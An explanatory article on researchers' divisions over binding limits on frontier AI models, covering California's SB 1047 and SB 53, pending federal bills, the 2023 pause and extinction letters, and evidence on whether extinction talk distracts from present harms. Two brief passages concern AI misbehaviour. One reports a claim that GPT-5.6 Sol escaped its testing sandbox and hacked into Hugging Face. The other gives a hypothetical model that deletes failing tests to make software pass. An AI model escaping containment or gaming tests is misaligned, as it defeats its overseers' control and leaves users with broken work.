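# How AI researchers divide over regulating frontier models, and the part played by fear of catastrophe

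## Frontier models, catastrophic risk and the kinds of law in dispute

AI researchers disagree about whether governments should place binding legal limits on the most capable AI models. The disagreement became public in 2023, when several of the field's best-known scientists warned that AI could cause human extinction and others of equal standing rejected the warning. It has continued in open letters, state and federal bills and, in 2026, calls for a slowdown from inside AI companies. Much of it concerns the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. California has had a law on such models since September 2025. In early December 2026, Congress had several bills before it but had passed none.

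### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time and usually very expensive to train. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was one in the summer of 2026. A chess program is not a frontier model, however well it plays, because it does only one thing.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or damage on a national or global scale, through misuse, accident or loss of control. An example of misuse would be a small group getting expert help from a model to make a biological weapon. Legislators have set low numerical thresholds for catastrophe. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with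 a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A federal draft of June 2026 left out the words "single incident", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under that draft, harm spread over several events could count.

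Existential risk is the risk of a catastrophe that would end humanity or permanently remove its control over its future. The usual example is a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, that permanently takes power from people. The death of everyone alive would be about 160 million times the 50 casualties in the Californian statute. People use the word "catastrophe" for this whole range in public debate, which causes a good deal of misunderstanding.

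Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Politicians now illustrate it with an incident from the summer of 2026. The office of Rep. Lieu, a sponsor of a bill that would require a guaranteed means of shutdown, said that GPT-5.6 Sol "escaped its testing sandbox, and hacked its way into Hugging Face", a company that hosts AI models for download. Such an escape does not fully meet the definition if the developer can still switch the model off, and researchers interpret these incidents differently.

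Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. For example, a programmer who tells a model to make failing software pass its tests wants working software. A model that deletes the tests follows the instruction literally but leaves the software broken.

An open-weight model, such as one of Meta's Llama models, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall the parameters once they are on other people's computers, which complicates any law that holds the developer responsible. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported that opponents of SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, feared developers might be held responsible for what customers did with a model after changing it.

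### What the laws would oblige a developer to do

The mildest kind of law is a disclosure law, which requires a developer to tell the public or a government office how it assesses and manages risk, and to report serious incidents. SB 53 works largely this way. A large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. It must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. But the developer writes its own framework and chooses the level of capability at which its precautions begin.

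Compulsory testing takes away some of that choice by requiring developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities or admit outsiders who do. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that were pending in early December 2026. Two of them, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, rely on independent organisations to do the checking. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use.

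Liability makes developers pay for harm their models cause and lets them decide which precautions are worth the cost. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. SB 1047 was narrower, according to its author, State Senator Scott Wiener. Goldman quoted him as saying that the state's attorney general could sue only if a developer had skipped the safety evaluation or the precautions and a catastrophe had then occurred. Opponents found the bill's wording much vaguer than Wiener's description.

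The core of the MONITOR Act is approval before release, which means a developer must get a regulator's permission before putting a model on the market. A power to stop a release is somewhat milder, because the developer can release the model unless an official intervenes. The SAFE AI Act includes such a power for emergencies, along with civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

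A limit on the pace of development restricts how fast a developer may increase its models' capabilities or the resources that go into them. The SAFE AI Act was the first bill to contain one. It would let CAISI, a federal AI testing centre, impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They also note that most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long time in this field.

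Finally, prohibition bars developers from building a certain kind of system. Sanders and Casar propose this for superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, with up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for firms. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. It defines superintelligence more broadly than usual, to include any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. A strict regulator might apply that definition to models well short of superintelligence in the usual sense.

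This order is rough, because a liability law with unlimited damages could worry a developer more than a lenient licensing office, and most of the bills combine several kinds of duty. The most important distinction in the dispute is between voluntary commitments and binding limits, which are legal duties backed by penalties and range from compulsory testing to a ban. Disclosure laws are a borderline case, since they carry penalties but let the company decide what safety measures to take. In a letter to the US Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied organisations objected to relying on voluntary commitments, which they said "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

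### Thresholds: which developers a law covers

Legislators apply these duties only above a threshold, since no one in this dispute proposes to license every student who trains a small model. The most common threshold is based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53 and the July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, which Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised, both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set a threshold at 10^25.

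Engineers can estimate the figure before training starts. A common rule of thumb is

compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) in use for each fragment of text, and D is the number of fragments, or tokens, in the training data. A model with one trillion such parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the American line. SB 53 counts later training of the same model as well, so anything over a further 10^25 operations of fine-tuning would bring its developer under the law.

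A compute threshold lets a company know in advance whether a law covers it. But compute measures the effort that goes into training a model and is only a proxy for danger. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold can do what once took a model above it. California's legislature conceded in SB 53 that smaller models might pose catastrophic risk in future, and from 2027 a state department must advise each year on whether the law's definitions are still suitable. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

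Other thresholds are financial. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a compute threshold. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The July FRONTIER text has two tiers, both measured over three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, while a "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. The office of Rep. Obernolte, who introduced the text with Trahan, said that linking the tiers to spending would spare smaller firms unnecessary red tape. But because each tier requires both revenue and spending, a laboratory that spent billions on research and sold almost nothing would fall into neither.

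The thresholds in SB 1047 did not satisfy its critics. Some pointed out that thresholds can be changed, and an analysis for the California Assembly shows that amendments would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, agreed with the aim of making developers accountable but told Goldman that public and philanthropic groups also train models of this size. Others feared regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Exempting small firms does not fully address that worry, because many of them build on open-weight models from large firms and would suffer if those firms stopped releasing them.

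### How likely a catastrophe is, and whether law should act on it

Public debate tends to merge these two questions, so that a person who fears catastrophe must want regulation and a person who opposes a bill must think the fear absurd. A little notation helps to separate them. Let p₀ be the chance of a catastrophe without a given law and p₁ the chance with it. Let L be the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C everything the law costs, including benefits that people forgo. The law is worth having if

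(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

Suppose two researchers both put p₀, the probability of catastrophe without the law, at 10%. One supports the law because they expect compulsory testing to halve that probability. The other opposes it because they expect a foreign laboratory to build the same model anyway, which would leave p₁, the probability with the law, at 10%. A third researcher, who puts p₀ at only 1%, may still support the law if L, the loss from a catastrophe, is very large.

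The estimate of p₀ matters because it limits what any law can achieve. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the extremes among researchers. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun regards it as effectively zero. If the chance is zero, a law against extinction has no risk to reduce. But these estimates concern existential risk, so they are little help in judging a statute with a threshold of 50 casualties. Someone who finds extinction absurd can consistently expect an AI-assisted cyberattack to do a billion dollars of damage.

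Supporters of the same bill also differ on how likely catastrophe is. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quoted two AI company employees who backed the ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said only that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", and thought that was reason enough for a ban.

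### The people and three broad positions

Most of the researchers discussed below hold views close to one of three positions. Supporters of binding limits think the risk of catastrophe justifies imposing them now. Extinction sceptics think extinction caused by AI is too unlikely or too speculative to base laws on. Present-harms critics want regulation to address harms AI already causes, such as discrimination by automated systems, and think talk of extinction diverts attention from them.

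| Person | Known for | Affiliation (end of 2025 unless dated) | Position on binding limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Pioneer of neural networks; Nobel Prize in Physics, 2024 | University of Toronto, emeritus | For; backed SB 1047 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Pioneer of deep learning; Turing Award, 2018 | Université de Montréal; LawZero, a safety non-profit | For; backed SB 1047 |
| Yann LeCun | Image-recognition networks; Turing Award, 2018 | New York University; AMI Labs, a start-up | Against limits on research and models |
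| Andrew Ng | Founding Google Brain; online teaching | DeepLearning.AI; AI Fund | Against limits on models, for rules on harmful uses |
| Fei-Fei Li | ImageNet, the image collection behind modern computer vision | Stanford University; World Labs | Against SB 1047, for transparency rules |
| Stuart Russell | Co-author of a leading AI textbook | University of California, Berkeley | For, including proof of safety before release |
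| Timnit Gebru | Studies of bias in face recognition | Distributed AI Research Institute | For law on present harms |
| Margaret Mitchell | Standard documentation for AI models ("model cards") | Hugging Face | For law on present harms |
| Arvind Narayanan | Co-author of *AI Snake Oil* | Princeton University | Against licensing, for transparency |
| Sayash Kapoor | Co-author of *AI Snake Oil* | Princeton University | Against licensing, for transparency |
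| Dario Amodei | Co-founder of Anthropic | Anthropic, chief executive (2026) | For federal oversight |

Hinton, Bengio and Russell clearly support binding limits, LeCun is the best-known extinction sceptic, and Gebru and Mitchell focus their criticism on present harms. The others are harder to place. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction is too speculative to base policy on, but much of their work exposes AI products that fail people today. Ng opposed SB 1047 and, in the same interview with Goldman, asked for a law against non-consensual deepfake pornography. Li also opposed that bill, then helped lead the state working group whose principles SB 53 cites.

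Amodei fits worst, because he takes catastrophic risk as seriously as most supporters of binding limits, yet in June 2024 he called the regulation in SB 1047 premature and wanted an industry consensus first. By September 2026 he was among the executives urging a reluctant President Trump to support government oversight. When Anthropic's draft of a federal bill leaked the next month, safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

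## The open letters of 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model open to the public. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Some of the best-known researchers in the field signed it, and others publicly attacked it within a day.

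### The pause letter and the people who signed it

The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all the main developers. If the companies did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write common, independently audited safety rules that would make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on existing models could continue during the pause.

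The institute's staff, who wrote the letter with advice from Bengio and Russell, gave a wide range of reasons. They asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda or take over all the jobs, and whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". A reader could worry about propaganda without believing that such minds would replace people.

By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. Bengio and Russell signed it, as did John Hopfield, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hinton. Another signatory was Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, the method of training a system through rewards. Elon Musk's signature drew much of the press attention. IoT World Today, in *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI*, found a few early signatories from Google, DeepMind and Microsoft and none from OpenAI. Some of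 the early signatures were false, and the institute admitted that people had maliciously added others' names before it had a proper check in place.

In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, a post on his website, Bengio gave reasons for slowing AI development that had little to do with extinction. He feared that people would use chatbots to manipulate voters and that a few companies would gain too much power. He said it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous, though he thought someone might build dangerous autonomous systems in future. He also distanced himself from longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is one of our main moral duties, and called harms to people alive today "much more tangible". He had little hope that the companies would stop, but he wanted a public debate and rules that would apply to every competitor.

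Many other signatories had similar reservations. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none of them had expected a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. The sample is small, and people with doubts may have been especially keen to explain themselves. Still, signing the pause letter is poor evidence that someone expected extinction.

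### Why other prominent researchers refused

Hinton opposed the pause, calling it "utterly unrealistic" in Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023). He still considered AI an existential risk, close enough to deserve hard work and a lot of resources straight away.

LeCun and Ng rejected both the pause and the fear behind it. LeCun wrote on Twitter that he disagreed with the letter's premise, and later deleted the post. Kahn (2023) reports in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that Ng called the pause "a terrible idea". In April they explained their views in an online conversation, transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*.

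LeCun mainly argued that governments should regulate products and leave research alone. Drugs and aircraft have to meet safety rules before the public can use them, and he accepted the same for AI products. He said that delaying research would only reduce the knowledge people need to make the technology safer. He also thought it premature to design safeguards for human-level AI while nobody had a blueprint for it, much as nobody could have designed seatbelts before cars existed.

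The distinction between research and products is hard to apply to a frontier model. LeCun himself said in the same conversation that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, but the institute wanted to stop the training of such models, which happens before customers use them. Rules that take effect at release can deal with dangers that begin when people use a model, but they come too late to prevent the theft of a trained model before release or any damage it might do inside the laboratory.

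Ng emphasised the benefits people would lose, such as better tools for education and health care. He also thought human-level AI was perhaps 30 to 50 years away, and could not see how a six-month pause so early would help. This second argument depends heavily on his estimate, because if human-level AI were five years away, six months would be a tenth of the time left to prepare.

Ng accepted some limits on research. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute cited a precedent from biology. Scientists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA, and at a conference at Asilomar in 1975 they agreed on rules for resuming them safely. Ng thought those rules had been a good idea, because a new pathogen could escape and infect people. He saw no realistic risk that an AI would escape and outwit billions of people, and thought this would remain implausible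 for decades or even centuries. So he disagreed with the letter largely about p₀, the probability of catastrophe without a law. Had his estimate been higher, his reasoning about DNA would have supported some restriction on AI.

An audience member asked the two men what would justify a pause. LeCun answered that a developer should stop deploying a product if a small trial revealed real harm, and said that cars and aircraft had become safe through such corrections. This approach works if the first serious failure is small enough to learn from. Benjamin Rosman, a signatory whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, doubted that it would be. He thought that in one possible future "you only have one shot at getting something right".

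Some critics found the letter too mild. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned of extinction for many years, wanted a complete halt to AI scaling. Whether someone endorsed the letter is therefore weak evidence of how much they fear catastrophe.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it.

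Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Russell and Barto, who had supported the pause, also signed. This time, so did the heads of the companies that a pause would have stopped: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. Neither LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, nor Ng signed.

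Researchers who disagreed about the pause could sign this statement because it contained no proposal. The organisers had shortened the text to make it as widely acceptable as possible, according to the technology site TechYes. The centre said that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement would let them see how many colleagues shared their concern.

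The signatories agreed that the chance of extinction (p₀ in the notation of the previous section) was high enough, and the loss (L) great enough, to deserve attention from governments. They took no position on the chance that would remain under a particular law (p₁) or on what that law would cost (C). Hinton could therefore sign while thinking a pause impossible, and Altman could sign while his company trained its next model. "Global priority" could mean a treaty, a licensing office or more money for alignment research.

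The statement is better evidence of concern than the pause letter, because signatories had only one claim to agree with. But it contains no probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both endorse it. Still, it shows that by May 2023 many leading scientists, and the people who ran three of the main laboratories, took the possibility seriously enough to sign.

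### The reply of the present-harms critics

The first work cited in the pause letter was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Its title refers to the idea that such models put words together by statistical pattern, without understanding them. Google had dismissed one of the authors, Timnit Gebru, in a dispute partly about the paper. On 31 March 2023, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Emily Bender and their colleagues rejected the letter's reasoning but agreed with several of its proposals.

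They agreed that people should be able to tell synthetic media from real media, and that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions for everyone else. Their demands went further in some respects. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to take responsibility for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including the workers who filter disturbing output and the artists whose work companies take for training.

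They objected to the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds". They argued that such language exaggerates what the systems can do and leads people to trust the output too much. Talk of autonomous machines also obscures who is responsible for harm. If a lender's software refuses loans to black applicants, the people responsible are those who built it and those who chose to use it. They also thought that imagined futures distracted from exploited workers, the flood of synthetic media and the growing power of a few companies.

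Part of this criticism is unfair. Gebru and colleagues wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, but it listed propaganda as a danger and proposed watermarking and liability for harm caused by AI. The institute replied that it was also deeply concerned about discrimination and misinformation, and that it had supported the EU's AI Act. The critics were right that the letter contained nothing about the treatment of workers or the taking of data. Their point about responsibility does not depend on how likely extinction is, because even a very dangerous system has owners who decided to build it.

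Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, made a more personal criticism of Hinton. She told O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, that she was upset he had not spoken out during his decade at Google, especially after Gebru's dismissal in 2020. Google had forced Mitchell out too. She called it a privilege that Hinton could pass over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography "to worry about something farther off". This is a serious complaint about Hinton's priorities and his loyalty to colleagues, but it does not bear on whether he is right about extinction, since a person can neglect one danger and still judge another correctly.

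The complaint about distraction soon spread beyond this group. Aidan Gomez, a co-author of the 2017 paper behind modern language models and head of the AI company Cohere, told O'Brien that talk of extinction harmed "real pragmatic policy efforts". In June the journal *Nature* published an editorial asking people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a later article on how the public debates such risks, quotes the editorial and disputes it.

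Gebru and Ng agreed that fear of superintelligent machines was hype, but Ng concluded that governments should avoid slowing the technology down, while Gebru and her co-authors concluded that governments should regulate what companies were already doing. A researcher's disbelief in extinction from AI is therefore a poor predictor of whether they support regulation.

### The quarrel over motives in autumn 2023

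At the end of October the argument turned to whether the people giving the warnings were sincere. According to VentureBeat, Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were "lying" about some of AI's risks to provoke strict regulation and shut out competitors. He wrote in his newsletter that his greatest fear was that lobbyists would use exaggerated risks, such as extinction, to obtain rules that suppressed open-source software. He also made this argument to the US Senate.

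LeCun agreed with only half of this. He joked that at least one large company, his own employer Meta, was releasing its models openly and "not lying about AI existential risk", but added that "lying" was not a word he had used. He thought some technology leaders were sincerely worried but wrong. He attributed their error to a superiority complex, which made them think it acceptable to build powerful AI themselves but dangerous to let the public have it. He also thought they were mistaken in believing that superhuman AI was close and would resemble the language models of the day.

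Hinton, who had left Google in May to speak freely, replied to Ng in public. Ng's theory fits Hinton poorly, because he no longer worked for a company that strict rules might protect. It fits Bengio no better, because he was the only one of the three 2018 Turing Award winners who had never taken a job with a large technology company. That autumn Bengio wrote in a Canadian newspaper that the risks kept him up at night, especially when he thought of his grandson.

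The policies Hinton and Bengio proposed are further evidence against the theory. A week earlier, with 22 other academics and experts, they had called on companies and governments to devote a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety. A company looking for cheap protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for that.

Ng's charge is more plausible for executives, who might gain from rules that small competitors could not afford to follow. But Meta also had an interest in the outcome because it gave its models away. Rules that held a developer responsible for every modified copy would have hurt it more than a company that kept its models private. Both sides had possible financial motives, but these are not evidence of how dangerous AI is. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio stayed friends, at least in public. LeCun posted a photograph of the three of them and wrote that people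 could disagree about important things and still be good friends.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Researchers have since tested part of the complaint about distraction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely these were or how large their impact would be.

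The extinction headlines raised concern about extinction. On a scale of 1 to 5, they increased AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If fear of extinction crowded out other worries, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen as well. The table shows how the headlines affected those ratings. The P-values are adjusted for the number of tests, and by the usual standard, a value under 0.05 marks a result that chance would seldom produce.

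| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
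| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, but only one of the six is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in the second experiment, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, where each person rated every statement instead of one of each kind. Participants consistently thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

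This is good evidence against the idea that a person who reads about extinction stops caring about bias. It is weaker evidence about the news as a whole. The participants read a few headlines once, and they could rate themselves as more worried about everything, whereas an editor with one free slot or a senator with time for one hearing has to choose one issue over another.

Studies of news content give more direct evidence of what editors choose to publish. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort the harms reported in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could fall into several categories. Of the American articles, 37.3% reported social, economic or environmental harm, 31.1% malicious use, 20.2% discrimination and toxic content, and 20.0% failures or limitations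 of AI systems. The last category covers ordinary unreliability as well as loss of control and extinction, so the share of articles about extinction must have been smaller.

Extinction did not dominate the coverage in this sample, but Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls. Newspapers with paywalls may cover the subject differently. It is also unclear from the totals whether stories about extinction displaced other stories after the letters appeared.

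The tone of the coverage did change. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared news texts from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and found that the share of language expressing a warning rose up to threefold. References to "AI risks" that didn't specify the risks also became more common. This gives the critics some support, since vague alarm does little to help someone whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a loan. But vagueness about risks is a different fault from neglecting present harms in favour of extinction.

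It is harder to establish whether legislators neglect present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) judges the distraction argument largely unsupported, partly because Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems while the state was debating future risks. One state is not much evidence, but it shows that a legislature can do both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result for individuals but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Those are the resources that the present-harms critics compete for, so their complaint remains plausible there, though unproven.

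### What the letters left undecided

Neither letter named a law, and the extinction statement did not list any measures. The pause letter listed things governments should set up, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, a system of audits and liability for harm. It did not rank them, propose penalties or define "more powerful than GPT-4". Mitchell complained about the missing definition in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute then suggested using the total computation in a training run, the measure that legislators later adopted for their thresholds.

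The pause signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed all favoured some regulation, but they wanted very different rules. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, wanted outsiders to be able to examine training data, but did not want OpenAI to stop its work. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought nobody could safely develop a system more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of extinction was reason enough not to try. Barto wanted strong rules for industry that did not inhibit research, a position close to the one LeCun took in arguing against the letter.

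People have to choose among these positions when they respond to a bill, because a bill states who must do what and what happens if they refuse. Bengio and Amodei both signed the extinction statement. A year later, when California's legislature was considering SB 1047, Bengio supported the bill and Amodei's company asked for amendments. After the legislature changed the text, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain.

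## California's two frontier AI bills: SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047 made researchers who had signed or refused to sign the 2023 letters take a position on a legal text. California state senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The final version passed the state Senate in August by 29 votes to 9, according to his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a milder bill that Wiener also wrote.

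### What SB 1047 required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. In June 2024, an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that computing power, so the bill would have applied to the next generation of models.

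The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill did not give a number for "mass casualties".

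Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, how the tests accounted for changes people might make to the model after training, and when the developer would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, and the state's attorney general could ask for the full one.

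Before release, the developer had to run the tests and record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained that the model would cause or "materially enable" a critical harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident and could not punish employees who took their concerns to the state.

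Reasonable care, the usual standard in American negligence law, is the care that a sensible person would take in the circumstances. Courts decide after the event whether someone took it. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would therefore have had to show that a developer had broken one of its duties, and a catastrophe alone would not have been enough. If the violation had caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one, plus damages.

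### How the legislature changed the bill

People on both sides argued about different versions of the bill, and some objections were fair when made but out of date a few weeks later. The first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) asked developers to decide before training whether they could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model would have a hazardous capability. Those who could were exempt from most other duties, but had to certify their conclusion under penalty of perjury. The California Chamber of Commerce called a later version of this rule a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly committee also found the rule confusing and removed the exemption in June.

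The largest changes came in August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety's political arm, which sponsored the bill, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The legislature removed the penalty of perjury and a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division. It kept a nine-member board to oversee an existing agency, which would set thresholds and rules for auditors. Developers now had to take reasonable care, rather than give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Civil penalties now applied only after actual harm or an imminent threat, and the bill no longer listed deleting a model among the orders a court could make.

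The blogger Zvi, who supported the bill, writes in *Guide to SB 1047* that Anthropic had asked for many of these changes. He accepted most of them but thought it "rather scary" to reserve serious fines for after a catastrophe. Any law that relies on liability has this weakness. The threat of a fine can deter carelessness, but no company can pay for more damage than it is worth, and after human extinction nobody would be left to bring a case. The attorney general could still have asked a court to block a dangerous release in advance, though courts grant such orders sparingly.

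### The case for the bill

Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* of 7 August 2024. They stressed that under the bill developers would not need a licence or permission to train or release a model, would assess their own risks, and would not face strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took every sensible precaution.

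The signatories thought some catastrophic risks might emerge within years rather than decades. They were uncertain about the nature and timing of these risks, but thought them probable enough to justify safety tests. They also argued that if the dangers were science fiction, as some investors claimed, companies should have no objection to being accountable for preventing them.

That reply overlooks the cost of compliance. A company with a harmless model would still have to write a protocol, pay an auditor and perhaps defend its judgement in court. In the notation used earlier, C, the cost of the law, is above zero even if p₀, the probability of catastrophe without it, is zero. But some of these costs looked small. Zvi cited a lightly traded prediction market, where people bet on future events, that implied an 81% chance that a company could get an audit for under $500,000, which is less than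 1% of the cost of training any covered model. The cost of uncertainty about what a court would consider reasonable is much harder to estimate.

Bengio defended the bill again a week later in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), an article that Wiener's office helped to arrange. He noted that its duties were close to promises leading companies had already made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. Turning those promises into law would stop a careful company from losing ground to a careless one. He also wrote that society could not let companies "grade their own homework", although he praised the bill for relying on their own risk assessments. The annual audit only partly resolves this tension, because an auditor would check whether the company had complied with the law, not decide whether the model was safe to release.

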